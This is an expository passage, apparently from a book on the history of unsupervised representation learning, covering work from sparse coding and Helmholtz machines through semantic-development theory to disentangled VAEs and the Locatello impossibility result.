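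Olshausen and Field first tried the method on artificial images composed of a few patterns from a known set, and it recovered the patterns. They then trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from photographs of natural scenes. Most became short edges or bars, each at its own position, orientation and scale. Principal components of such patches are instead stripes and blotches that extend across the whole patch. The learned patterns resemble the stimuli that simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to most strongly. Hinton describes the result as factor analysis with non-Gaussian hidden variables.

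The artificial images are better evidence than the photographs that the method can recover factors, because nobody knows the true factors of a photograph. Bell and Sejnowski found similar edge detectors with ICA in 1997, so the result doesn't depend on one algorithm. But both methods assume that the factors are sparse and independent, and edges in photographs are not independent, since one contour usually crosses several neighbouring positions. The patterns describe natural images efficiently under these assumptions, but they may not be what produced the images. The sparse autoencoders that researchers now apply to language models use a similar combination of reconstruction error and sparsity.

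### Depth from agreement

In his 1989 review, Hinton suggested two other ways to train a network without labels. It could learn to predict one patch of an image from neighbouring patches, which might lead it to discover edges. Or it could learn a hidden code that changes as slowly as possible over time, which makes sense if the causes of the input change more slowly than the input.

In 1992, Suzanna Becker and Hinton combined these ideas in a network that discovered depth in random-dot stereograms. A random-dot stereogram is a pair of images made of random dots, one image for each eye. Depth appears only in how far the dots in one image are shifted relative to those in the other.

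Their network consisted of separate modules, each with its own hidden units. Each module received a small patch from the left image and the corresponding patch from the right. The dots were random, so those in one patch could not be predicted from those in the next. But neighbouring parts of a smooth surface are at almost the same depth, so modules that received neighbouring patches could produce similar outputs by computing depth.

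If a and b are the outputs of two neighbouring modules and V stands for variance, training maximizes

I = ½ log₂ [V(a + b) / V(a − b)]

The denominator is small when the modules' outputs agree. The numerator keeps the modules from raising I just by making their outputs nearly constant. Suppose both outputs equal the depth, with variance 1, plus independent noise with variance 0.25. Then V(a + b) is 4 + 0.5 and V(a − b) is 0.5, so I is ½ log₂ 9, or about 1.6 bits. If the outputs were unrelated, the two variances would be equal and I would be zero. If the signal and noise are Gaussian, I is the information that the average of the two outputs carries about their common cause.

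After training, each module's output varied with depth, although nobody had given the network any depths. On curved surfaces, the depths of neighbouring patches are no longer nearly equal, so Becker and Hinton had the network compare each module's output with a weighted combination of its neighbours' outputs.

This method relies on an assumption about where the factor appears instead of assumptions about its distribution. It works only if the factor of interest is what the patches have in common. If the brightness of the dots also varied from one stereogram to the next, the modules could agree on brightness instead. Agreement also does not determine the scale, since two modules can agree equally well, apart from the effects of noise, if both output the square root of the depth.

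### The Helmholtz machine

Becker and Hinton's modules extract a factor but cannot generate images from it. In 1995, Peter Dayan, Hinton and colleagues introduced the Helmholtz machine, which, like the Boltzmann machine, is a generative model whose hidden units are latent variables that turn on and off at random. It replaces the Boltzmann machine's two-way connections with two separate sets of one-way connections. Generative weights lead from the top layer down to the data, and recognition weights lead from the data up.

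The program generates an example in one pass. It chooses a state for each unit in the top layer, then works downwards, turning on each unit with a probability that depends on the layer above. In a one-way network the probabilities add up to 1 automatically, so learning the generative weights does not require the Boltzmann machine's free phase. According to Hinton and Ghahramani's *Generative Models for Discovering Sparse Distributed Representations* (1997), Radford Neal realized in 1992 that this makes learning considerably more efficient.

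It is hard to work out which hidden states produced a given example. Hinton's 2007 review illustrates this with a house that can jump because a truck hits it or because of an earthquake. The two causes are independent, and each is about 22,000 times more likely to be absent than present. If the house jumps, either one explains it, and it is extremely unlikely that both happened. Evidence for the truck is therefore evidence against the earthquake, which is called explaining away. In a large network, computing the exact probabilities would mean considering every combination of hidden states.

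The recognition weights provide an approximation instead. Given the layer below, they assign each hidden unit its own probability of being on, independently of the other units in its layer. Dayan and Hinton, in *Varieties of Helmholtz Machine*, explain how learning can still work by using a quantity from physics called the free energy:

F = −log P(d) + Σ Q(h) log [Q(h) / P(h|d)]

Here P(d) is the probability of example d under the generative model. Q(h) is the probability the recognition weights give to hidden pattern h, and P(h|d) is its correct probability. The sum is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so F is never less than −log P(d). Lowering F therefore either makes the data more probable or makes the generative model easier to invert. Variational autoencoders later used the same bound.

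The wake-sleep algorithm trains the two sets of weights in turn. In the wake phase, the recognition weights choose hidden states for a real example, and each generative weight from a unit j to a unit i in the layer below changes by

Δwᵢⱼ = ε hⱼ(hᵢ − ĥᵢ)

where hᵢ is the state that the recognition pass chose (or the data, in the bottom layer) and ĥᵢ is the probability that the generative weights gave to unit i being on. In the sleep phase, the generative weights produce an artificial example, or fantasy, whose hidden causes are known exactly. Each recognition weight then changes by

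Δrⱼᵢ = ε hᵢ(hⱼ − ĥⱼ)

where hⱼ is now the true state of the cause and ĥⱼ the probability that the recognition weights gave to it.

These phases resemble the clamped and free phases of a Boltzmann machine, and each rule still uses only quantities available at the connection. But neither phase has to reach equilibrium, and learning doesn't depend on a small difference between two noisy averages.

The sleep phase does not reduce F exactly, because it measures the mismatch between Q and P in the wrong direction. When the house jumps in a fantasy, the cause is the truck half the time and the earthquake the other half. The recognition weights therefore learn to give each cause an independent probability of one half, so they select both causes a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time. This adds about 5.7 bits to F, whereas always choosing the truck would add only one bit.

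Dayan and Hinton report that wake-sleep worked well in practice, for example in building models of handwritten digits that could classify new ones. Hinton and Ghahramani were less satisfied, because even on small artificial problems they needed considerable adjustment to get hidden units that were easy to interpret. Wake-sleep also consistently failed to find the structure in a simple stereo task with two possible depths.

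They had more success with a new network, which used units that were either zero or positive and sampled the hidden states repeatedly to account for explaining away. They tested it on noisy 6 by 6 pixel images that contained either vertical or horizontal bars. Of the 24 units in the first hidden layer, twelve came to represent one each of the twelve possible bars, and the rest stayed off. The single unit in the layer above was on for 85 per cent of new images with vertical bars and off for 89 per cent of those with horizontal bars. Factor analysis with 24 factors found only patterns that extended across the whole image.

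On the stereo task, twelve first-layer units learned to detect a shift to the left and twelve a shift to the right. The top unit was on for 87 per cent of new images with a leftward shift and off for 91 per cent of those with a rightward shift. In both tasks the network learned a separate unit for a known factor. Its hidden units were sparse and could not be negative. Zhou and Klindt later found that single units matched single latent variables under these two conditions.

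### Do efficient codes reveal the true causes?

Dayan and Hinton had a general reason to expect generative models to find the right factors. Fitting a generative model is equivalent to looking for an efficient code, because an example needs fewer bits when the model assigns it a higher probability. With enough data, they argued, the most efficient way to code the data is "almost certainly" in terms of the process that generated it.

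Hinton and Zemel (1996), in *Minimizing Description Length in an Unsupervised Neural Network*, trained an autoencoder on 169 examples, each with two halves that each contained one of 13 patterns. Training minimized the number of bits needed to describe both the hidden code and the reconstruction errors. Given 30 binary features, the network used 26, one for each pattern in each half, and switched off the other four. This code was slightly wasteful because it did not capture that each half contains exactly one pattern. A network with two groups of 15 units, in which only one unit per group could be on at a time, consistently learned to use one group for each half. Its total description length was almost equal to the theoretical minimum.

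The shorter code matched the real structure. But Hinton and Zemel had arranged the hidden units in two competing groups, knowing that the data had two halves.

Coding efficiency is no basis for choosing between factors that give codes of the same length. Dayan and Hinton note that a Helmholtz machine with one hidden layer of linear units and Gaussian noise is equivalent to factor analysis, so it has the same rotation problem, however well it fits the data. Researchers could still hope that nonlinear models with independent, non-Gaussian factors would avoid this problem, as linear ICA does.

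### Why independence is not enough

In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed that if the factors may combine in any smooth, invertible way, there are always infinitely many sets of independent factors that explain the data, so independence alone cannot identify the original ones. The full proof appeared in the journal *Neural Networks* in 1999.

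It generalizes a construction that Darmois had published in 1952. Take any two observed variables, such as a reading mark x₁ and an arithmetic mark x₂. Define a new variable z as the proportion of children with the same reading mark who did worse in arithmetic:

z = P(arithmetic mark < x₂ | reading mark = x₁)

Among children with any given reading mark x₁, z is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so z and x₁ are independent. Together they determine the data completely, because a child's reading mark and rank among children with that mark are enough to work out the arithmetic mark.

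By this test, the reading mark itself is one of the independent factors. One could also start with the arithmetic mark and define a rank in reading. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out that any observed variable could then count as an independent component, which is absurd. The choice is not even limited to the observed variables, because one can replace x₁ with almost any smooth function of the two marks and then apply the same construction.

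The false factors can look natural. Suppose that the amounts of rain in the morning and in the afternoon are independent and follow the same exponential distribution, in which small amounts are common and large ones rare. Whatever the day's total, the share that fell in the morning is then spread evenly between 0 and 1. The total and the share are therefore also independent, and multiplying them gives the morning's rain. An analyst could explain each day's rain as the result of either a morning amount and an afternoon amount or a total and a share. Both explanations fit the data exactly with two independent, non-Gaussian factors.

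Linear ICA would return the morning and afternoon amounts, because no weighted sum of the data gives the share. This reason no longer applies if nonlinear mixing is allowed. Knowing the distributions of the true factors would not help either, because the second analyst can stretch the scales of the total and the share until both follow the same exponential distribution as the original amounts, and the two remain independent.

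A network could thus reproduce its training data perfectly, with statistically independent hidden units whose activations have the right distributions, and still have the wrong factors. The true factors could still in principle be decoded from the hidden units, since no information is lost, but decoding them might require a complicated function.

Restricting the mixing function can make the factors partly recoverable. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that if there are two factors and the mixing function preserves angles, as some map projections do, the solution is unique up to a rotation. Few real processes are likely to meet these conditions.

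The construction also assumes that observations are drawn independently, so their order carries no information. Suppose instead that wet mornings tend to follow wet mornings, while afternoon amounts are unrelated from day to day. Morning amounts are still independent of afternoon amounts, both within a day and across days. But a high morning share yesterday makes a wet morning, and therefore a higher total, more likely today. The second analyst's factors are thus independent within a day but dependent across days, so the order of the observations can be used to rule them out.

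## Why training finds hierarchical structure: the semantic networks, 1990 to 2026

Even if the data do not determine a unique set of factors, training gives a network's hidden layer one particular representation. In the family-tree network, that layer came to encode nationality and generation, but Hinton had no general theory of why. Psychologists in the PDP tradition studied the question with a network that learns facts about plants and animals. This network learns broad distinctions before narrow ones, and a mathematical analysis of a simpler network later explained this order.

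### Rumelhart's network of living things

Ross Quillian proposed that people store knowledge in a hierarchy. "Canary" points to "bird" and "bird" to "animal", so the hierarchy needs to store a fact about all animals only once. But a hierarchy that stores "has leaves" under "plant" must somehow cancel it for exceptions such as pines, which have needles.

In 1990 David Rumelhart trained a network on the facts in such a hierarchy without building the hierarchy into it. The network has an input unit for each of eight living things (pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon) and one for each of four relations (is a, is, can and has). When the inputs are "canary" and "can", the output units for "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing" should come on. The item units alone feed the first hidden layer, which has eight units called representation units, and a second hidden layer combines their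 activity with the relation.

Training starts from small random weights, so the eight items initially produce nearly identical patterns on the representation units. The patterns for plants separate from those for animals first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual species from one another. Each separation happens fairly quickly, with little change in between.

Rumelhart then added an input unit for "sparrow" and trained only the weights from that unit, using the single fact that a sparrow is a bird, an animal and a living thing. The new unit came to produce nearly the same pattern as "robin" and "canary". Without further training, the network's outputs for "sparrow" included that it can grow, move and fly and that it has wings and feathers.

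The categories were not entirely hidden in this experiment, because "bird" and "animal" were among the desired outputs for the "is a" questions. The network could have learned the grouping partly from these labels.

### Children and patients

Timothy Rogers and James McClelland used Rumelhart's network as a model of how children acquire knowledge and how brain disease destroys it. Children generally learn broad distinctions before narrow ones, although psychologists disagree about how broad the first ones are. *Précis of semantic cognition* (2008) also set out to explain why children sometimes hold beliefs that contradict their own experience. The network makes this kind of mistake partway through training, when it predicts that the pine has leaves although no training example pairs the two. It stops making this error later in training.

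Children learn "dog" and "bird" before "animal", which seems to contradict the model. Rogers and McClelland therefore trained a larger network on 21 living things. Dogs appeared eight times as often as any other land animal, and everyday names appeared more often than general or specialised ones. The network's hidden patterns still separated plants from animals first, but it learned the everyday names earliest. For a while it also labelled goats as dogs, as small children do.

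Patients with semantic dementia, a degenerative disease of the temporal lobes, lose knowledge in roughly the reverse order. One patient called a picture of an eagle a duck in September 1991, a bird in March 1992 and a horse in March 1993. Another copied a picture of a swan from memory after a ten-second delay and gave it four legs.

Rogers and McClelland simulated the disease by adding random noise to the inputs of the representation units. The canary's pattern lies close to the robin's, further from those of the fish and much further from those of the plants. A little noise can therefore move it into another bird's region, but moving it out of the animals' region takes much more. The damaged network stopped producing "sing" for the canary long before it stopped producing "grow", and it began to attribute leaves to pines again.

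Rogers and McClelland wrote most of the properties in the training data by hand, which limits what the model can show about learning from experience. In *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition*, Gureckis and colleagues later recreated several of the model's results from raw image pixels.

### A theory for linear networks

These simulations showed that the broad distinctions came first, but not which property of the data was responsible. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, answered this for a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has no relation units and no S-shaped curves. The hidden activations and the predicted properties of an item x are

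h = W¹x

ŷ = W²h = W²W¹x

where W¹ and W² are tables of weights. A network with a single table equal to W²W¹ would compute exactly the same outputs, so the hidden layer adds nothing to what the network can represent. It does change how the network learns.

If the program changes the weights slowly and the input code gives no clue about which items are similar, learning depends only on the correlations between items and properties. Singular value decomposition splits the table of these correlations, Σ, into a sum of modes:

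Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each mode, v is a pattern over the items, u is the corresponding pattern over the properties, and s is the strength of the link between them. The v patterns are at right angles to each other, and so are the u patterns. Principal components come from the same kind of calculation, applied to the covariances within one set of variables.

Suppose that the first layer transmits a mode with strength c and the second with strength d. The network's overall strength for this mode is a = cd, and the correct value is s. Gradient descent changes the two layers at the rates

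τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)

τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

where τ (tau) is a time constant that depends on the step size. Each layer's rate of change is proportional to the strength of the other, because a change in one has little effect on the output while the other is weak. With small initial weights, c and d are nearly equal, and the equations combine to

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Learning is slow at first because a is small, and slow at the end because the remaining error, s − a, is small. In between it is fast. The solution is the S-shaped curve

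a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is the initial strength. The mode reaches half its final strength at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). Apart from the slowly changing logarithm, the learning time is inversely proportional to s, so a mode that is twice as strong takes about half as long.

In a network without a hidden layer, the strength b of a mode follows τ db/dt = s − b, where s is its final strength. If all modes start from zero, each reaches half its final strength at 0.69τ, whether it is strong or weak. The network therefore needs a hidden layer to learn broad distinctions before fine ones.

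### Four living things

Saxe and colleagues illustrate the theory with four items and seven properties, which could be as follows:

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No row names a category. "Animal" and "plant" are present only in the way the properties go together.

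Each item has three properties. It shares two of them with its partner (canary with salmon, oak with rose) and one with each of the other two items. These counts give the square of each mode's strength. For the mode in which all four items have the same sign, it is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. For animals against plants, the shared properties across the divide count negatively, which gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. For canary against salmon it is 3 − 2 = 1, and the same for oak against rose. With an initial strength of 0.0001, the formulas give these times:

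| Mode | Strength | Half learned at | Share learned by 3.5τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four alike | 2.65 | 1.9τ | 100% |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.8τ | 91% |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 4.6τ | 10% |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 4.6τ | 10% |

The first mode captures what all living things have in common, such as growing. The next mode separates animals from plants. It comes before the two narrower distinctions because it accounts for more of the table than either of them. It involves all four items, and the properties that animals share, or that plants share, all push the weights in a consistent direction.

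The network in this example also makes a wrong prediction like the one about pines. At 3.5τ, its prediction for "flies" is 0.53 for the canary, 0.43 for the salmon and 0.02 for the oak and the rose. It has learned to separate animals from plants but barely distinguishes the canary from the salmon, and half of the animals in its training data can fly. Once it learns the third mode, the prediction for the salmon falls to zero. A network without a hidden layer that starts from zero never makes this error, because it learns all the modes at the same relative rate, so their contributions to "salmon flies" always cancel.

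The theory also predicts how far the network extends a new fact. If the network learns that a canary has an unfamiliar property by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to that property, its prediction for another item depends on how similar that item's hidden pattern is to the canary's. At 3.5τ, the prediction is 0.91 for the salmon and 0.24 for the rose. After training, the predictions are lower, at 0.37 and 0.14. Children likewise become more cautious with age about extending a new fact to distantly related things.

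### What the theory fixes and what it leaves open

The result holds beyond these four items. Saxe and colleagues generated artificial data from a family tree of species. Each property starts at the root as +1 or −1 and has a small chance of changing sign along every branch. They proved that the modes of such data match the branches of the tree, and that the modes for broader branches are stronger. The network therefore learns the tree from the top down, though the training examples never include the tree.

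With other data, the network can learn distinctions in a different order. If the groups at a middle level of the hierarchy differ enough from each other, their modes can be stronger than the broad ones, and the network learns them first. Distinctions can also cut across the hierarchy, as sex does among animals, and these have their own modes.

Some categories are too weak to learn. Suppose that a category consists of Kₒ items and K_f properties in a world of Nₒ items and N_f properties. A category property occurs in a category item with probability p, and everything else occurs with probability q. Saxe and colleagues define the category's coherence as

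C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

and show that the network does not learn the category at all if C is 1 or less. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties, p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can find it. One with 35 of each has a coherence of 0.97, and the network cannot.

The theory does not determine what any single hidden unit will represent. The solution for the first layer is W¹ = R√A Vᵀ, where A contains the current strengths of the modes, V the item patterns, and R is an arbitrary rotation. In the four-item network, the distinction between animals and plants is decodable and has its own direction, which one could find from the hidden patterns without labels. Whether any single unit represents it depends on R, and therefore on the random initial weights. The last two modes are not unique as directions, because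 they have the same strength. One could replace them with "canary and oak against salmon and rose" and "canary and rose against salmon and oak", which describe the data just as well but do not correspond to sensible categories.

Networks with different random starting weights can learn the same similarities between items, as the three NETtalk networks did. Saxe and colleagues proved that if two linear networks solve the same task with the smallest possible weights, the similarities between their hidden patterns must be identical. Networks that start from small random weights come close to this. Networks that start from large ones can learn the same outputs, but the similarities between their hidden patterns differ from one network to the next. So even in a linear network, correct outputs do not guarantee that the hidden layer reflects the structure of the data.

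A linear network cannot do much of what Rumelhart's could, such as changing its response to "canary" depending on the relation. Saxe and colleagues list context-dependent computation, dementia and the assignment of items to roles among the phenomena that need a nonlinear theory. Their evidence that the linear account carries over to nonlinear networks is that plots of the hidden patterns during training branch in much the same way for the linear theory and for an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network.

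### Fractured representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that gradient descent often fails to find such orderly structure in nonlinear networks. They call a representation fractured if the network handles one concept with several separate mechanisms, such as one way of adding for pencils and another for chickens. They call it entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, such as hair colour and the leaves in the background of a picture.

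Their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and its distance from the centre, and outputs the colour there. A hidden unit's activations across all the points also form a picture, which shows everything the unit does.

Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, and the visitor chose the parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm then changed the weights of the networks that drew them and occasionally added units. Over many generations, visitors bred a picture of a skull that nobody had set out to make. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights and using gradient descent, to draw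 the same skull.

The evolved network and the trained network produce skull pictures that look identical. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, most hidden units show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers. When Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time, changing some weights in the evolved network widened the mouth or closed one eye, while changes in the trained network distorted the skull in meaningless ways.

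The trained network might contain the same features as the evolved one, but along rotated axes, as in Saxe's theory. Kumar and colleagues therefore looked at the principal components of its layers and changed all the weights together in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of axes. The trained network's skull image still lost its shape, while the evolved network's changed in meaningful ways. They found the same contrast for two other Picbreeder images, and the trained networks remained disorderly with a different activation function.

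These experiments show that a network can produce correct outputs and still be disorderly inside, but they are weaker evidence about what training does in general. The trained network learned from one skull with one mouth, so mouth width did not vary in its data. The two networks also differ in history as well as method, because the evolved network descends from many different pictures and its ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull. The trained network did not have to generalize either, since its training data included every point of the picture, whereas the family-tree network had only six person units and so had to reuse what people had in common. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on two, four or eight skulls to see whether it discovers the symmetry, but they did not do this.

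Their evidence about large models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong every time when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have learned a single method of adding, or it may have learned separate methods that cover more cases, and its answers alone are not enough to tell which.

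*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the problem in causal terms. Two representations can be equivalent on all observed data and still give different results when someone intervenes. On this reading, fracture concerns the standard of use, and neither a low training error nor an accurate probe would rule it out.

### Training for regularity

Two of Kumar's coauthors, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, have since worked on a remedy. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) train an autoencoder, which they call a unified factored organizer, to reproduce another network's hidden activity. That network has to perform its task while keeping its hidden activity easy for the autoencoder to compress. A network trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly developed hidden units that followed the butterfly's shape more closely, though Sheppard and colleagues judged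 this by eye.

They also measured the effect on grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but answers new ones correctly only much later. They tested division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. With weight decay alone, a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, fitted the training examples in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to generalize. With the organizer added, the typical run of the fastest version needed about a twelfth as many steps as the typical run with only weight decay. These counts leave out the work of training the organizer.

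The speed-up suggests that regular hidden activity helps a network generalize. But the transformer without an organizer also eventually generalized, and its units gradually developed highly regular patterns under ordinary gradient descent with weight decay, so the method does not inevitably produce disorder. Sheppard and colleagues mention other work from 2026 on the same kind of picture-drawing networks, including a study of how depth and sparsity affect the quality of their representations. They also cite Cammarata's more optimistic suggestion that neural networks' representations are easier to understand than researchers had thought.

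No general theory yet predicts which networks will end up orderly. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) counts deep linear networks among a growing number of cases that researchers can solve exactly. Other researchers study networks as they become infinitely wide or deep, or look for simple laws that fit large models. Simon and colleagues expect this work to grow into a "mechanics" of learning that would support interpretability research much as physics supports biology. For now, they say, theory plays little part in how people train networks. The equations of training are known, but their nonlinear interactions make them hard to solve, and nobody has a simple description of data such as ordinary text. Saxe's theory avoids both difficulties because it applies to linear networks and its predictions for hierarchies assume data from a known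 tree.

### How philosophers judge the PDP programme

In *Connectionist Models of Cognition*, Thomas and McClelland describe three early reactions to neural networks as models of the mind. Some theorists dismissed them as a way of implementing existing theories, others saw them as a replacement for the view of the mind as a symbol processor, and a third group regarded them as a kind of statistical model. For years, such networks seemed unable to handle problems as large as vision or natural language. By the time Rogers and McClelland reviewed the programme in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25* (2014), deep networks built on its ideas were successfully recognizing objects and speech.

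Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, concludes that deep learning has fulfilled the programme's promise. He quotes the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who wrote in 2002 that there were "principled reasons" why such networks could not explain structured thinking, and says that their opponents now seem to have been wrong. If AI systems are good models of human learning, which he leaves open, he thinks they support a "modest but genuine" associationism, the view that people learn by gradually adjusting associations in response to experience. Rothschild argues that language models, image generators and game-playing systems all learn this way, by correcting errors against a target. He calls the support modest because these systems also need architectures that no associationist had imagined. He also accepts that it is still debatable how well they capture the systematic side of thought,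 which was Fodor and Pylyshyn's original complaint.

His verdict concerns how networks learn, and it would hold even if their hidden layers were as disorderly as the trained skull's. That disorder matters more to philosophers who ask whether a network understands its subject. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) connects Kumar's hypothesis with a dispute over whether neural networks can be explained. Prasetya argued in 2022 that they resist explanation because each needs its own enormously complex derivation, whereas a good scientific theory reuses a few patterns of reasoning. Erasmus and Brunet replied that a derivation can explain something without unifying much. The paper partly agrees with both sides, and accepts Prasetya's point that a typical trained network does not work from a small set of reusable principles.

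## Disentangled representations and the conditions for unique factors, 2013 to 2026

Neither the data nor gradient descent guarantees that a hidden unit will represent a single factor. In the 2010s, many researchers tried to design networks whose units would do so reliably, without labels. They called the result a disentangled representation. Its units are aligned with the factors, so each unit responds to changes in one factor and hardly at all to changes in the others.

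Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, generated 737,280 simple black-and-white images that became a standard test of how well networks recover hidden factors. The set has one image for every combination of three shapes (square, oval and heart), 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, six sizes and 40 angles. A network receives only the 4,096 pixels of each image and has to find the factors itself.

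### The variational autoencoder

Most attempts started from the variational autoencoder (VAE). *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) presented a method for training it on large datasets. Like the Helmholtz machine, the VAE has one network that generates data and another that infers the hidden causes. To generate an image, the VAE draws a value for each latent unit from the prior, a bell curve with mean zero and variance one. The generating network, called the decoder, turns these values, z, into a probability for each pixel. The other network, the encoder, takes an image x and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent unit, which together describe a range of plausible values.

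Training maximizes

L = E[log p(x|z)] − D(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures reconstruction. It is the average log probability that the decoder gives to the original image when z comes from the encoder's distribution, q(z|x). The second term subtracts the distance between that distribution and the prior, p(z). With Gaussian units, this distance is

D = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

where the sum runs over the latent units. A unit with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image costs nothing and carries no information. A unit with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 for some image costs 2.3 nats, or about 3.3 bits. The second term therefore puts a price on information, and the network gains by paying it only if the reconstruction improves enough.

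L is the Helmholtz machine's free energy with the sign reversed. Kingma and Welling trained both networks on real data, without wake-sleep's fantasies, by writing each latent value as

z = μ + σε

where ε is random noise from a standard bell curve. The randomness now enters from outside, so back-propagation can pass through z to the encoder's weights.

### A higher price for information

Higgins and colleagues multiplied the second term by a constant β (beta):

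L = E[log p(x|z)] − β D(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

They hoped that setting β above 1 would force the network to find the most compact description of the images, with a separate unit for each independent factor. On the drawn shapes, with ten latent units and β = 4, one unit represented horizontal position, one vertical position and one size, while two shared the angle. In an ordinary VAE, where β is 1, every unit but one mixed at least two factors. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), a precursor of this work, also tried β = 0, which removes the penalty on the information the latent units carry, and the network learned a dense, entangled representation.

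To measure the difference, Higgins and colleagues generated pairs of images that shared the value of one factor and differed at random in the others. They averaged the absolute differences between the two images' codes over many pairs and trained a linear classifier to identify the shared factor from the result. The classifier was right 99.2 per cent of the time for the β-VAE, 61.6 per cent for the ordinary VAE and 44.1 per cent for an untrained VAE. But a model can score well without having one unit per factor, because the classifier can combine units, such as the two for angle. The first ten principal components of the pixels scored 84.9 per cent, although Higgins and colleagues note that such components do not generally align with the factors.

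A higher β also makes reconstructions blurrier, and the network can lose factors that change only a few pixels. If β is too high, the network has too little capacity for all the factors and mixes them again.

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, proposed an explanation for why a penalty on information should favour separate units, even though the prior is the same in every direction. An error of a few pixels in position damages a reconstruction much more than a small error in angle, so the network should encode position more precisely. Because the encoder adds noise to each unit independently, it can give two factors different precision only by putting them in different units. The preference for separate units therefore comes from this restriction on the encoder rather than from the data.

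Burgess and colleagues tested part of this idea with a simplified model that received the true factors and learned how precisely to transmit each. As they raised its capacity from 0.5 to 25 nats, it transmitted only position at first, then added size at about 6 nats, and shape and angle later. This order supports the claim that some factors matter more than others for reconstruction, but the model did not have to discover the factors itself.

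The explanation also does not account for why the β-VAE's position units lined up with the edges of the picture instead of its diagonals. A difference in precision cannot be the reason, because the model always divided its capacity equally between horizontal and vertical position. Higgins and colleagues found this alignment very common but acknowledged that nothing guarantees it. *Disentangling Action Sequences* (2020) points out that position can be described in infinitely many ways, including by distance and direction from a centre, and concludes that such models find the intended factors "by accident".

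### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can disentangle arbitrary data without labels unless it makes assumptions about both the data and the model. Hyvärinen and Pajunen had already shown in the 1990s that independence does not determine nonlinear factors. For any set of independent factors with a probability density, the 2018 proof constructs infinitely many false sets with exactly the same distribution, in which every false factor depends on every true one.

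Suppose that horizontal and vertical position are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The construction has three steps:

1. Replace each coordinate with the point on the bell curve that has the same share of values below it. The position (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0).
2. Rotate the pair. A turn of 45 degrees gives (0.91, 0.91), and the two new values are again independent and Gaussian.
3. Convert both values back to the even spread between 0 and 1, which gives (0.82, 0.82).

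If the shape now moves sideways to (0.5, 0.5), both false coordinates change to 0.5, even though the shape's height stays the same. A decoder that first undoes the three steps will draw the same images with the same frequencies, so more images cannot show which coordinates are the true ones.

The theorem applies to arbitrary data, and the factors in real data may be easier to recover. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem leaves out any structure that real generative processes have, and that a model may naturally converge on the right solution. Experiments were needed to find out whether existing methods did so.

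Locatello and colleagues trained six methods, including the β-VAE, on seven datasets. For each method and dataset, they tried six settings for how strongly training encouraged disentanglement, with 50 random starts per setting, for a total of 12,600 networks. On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and strength together explained 59 per cent. The remaining 41 per cent came from the random start, and a lucky run with poor settings often beat an unlucky one with good settings.

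A researcher without labels also had no reliable way to recognize the lucky runs, because reconstruction error and the other measures that need no labels did not consistently track the disentanglement scores. Locatello and colleagues also tried using labels on one dataset to choose settings, then applying those settings to another dataset and judging the results by a different score. The resulting network did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in only 54.9 per cent of trials.

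Greater disentanglement did not reliably allow a classifier to learn from fewer examples either, although this had been one of the main reasons for wanting it. Locatello and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because few of their networks were well disentangled. They also gave all the methods the same architecture and fixed the range of settings in advance, so some methods might have done better with other choices, though making those choices would again have required labels.

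### Adding an observed variable

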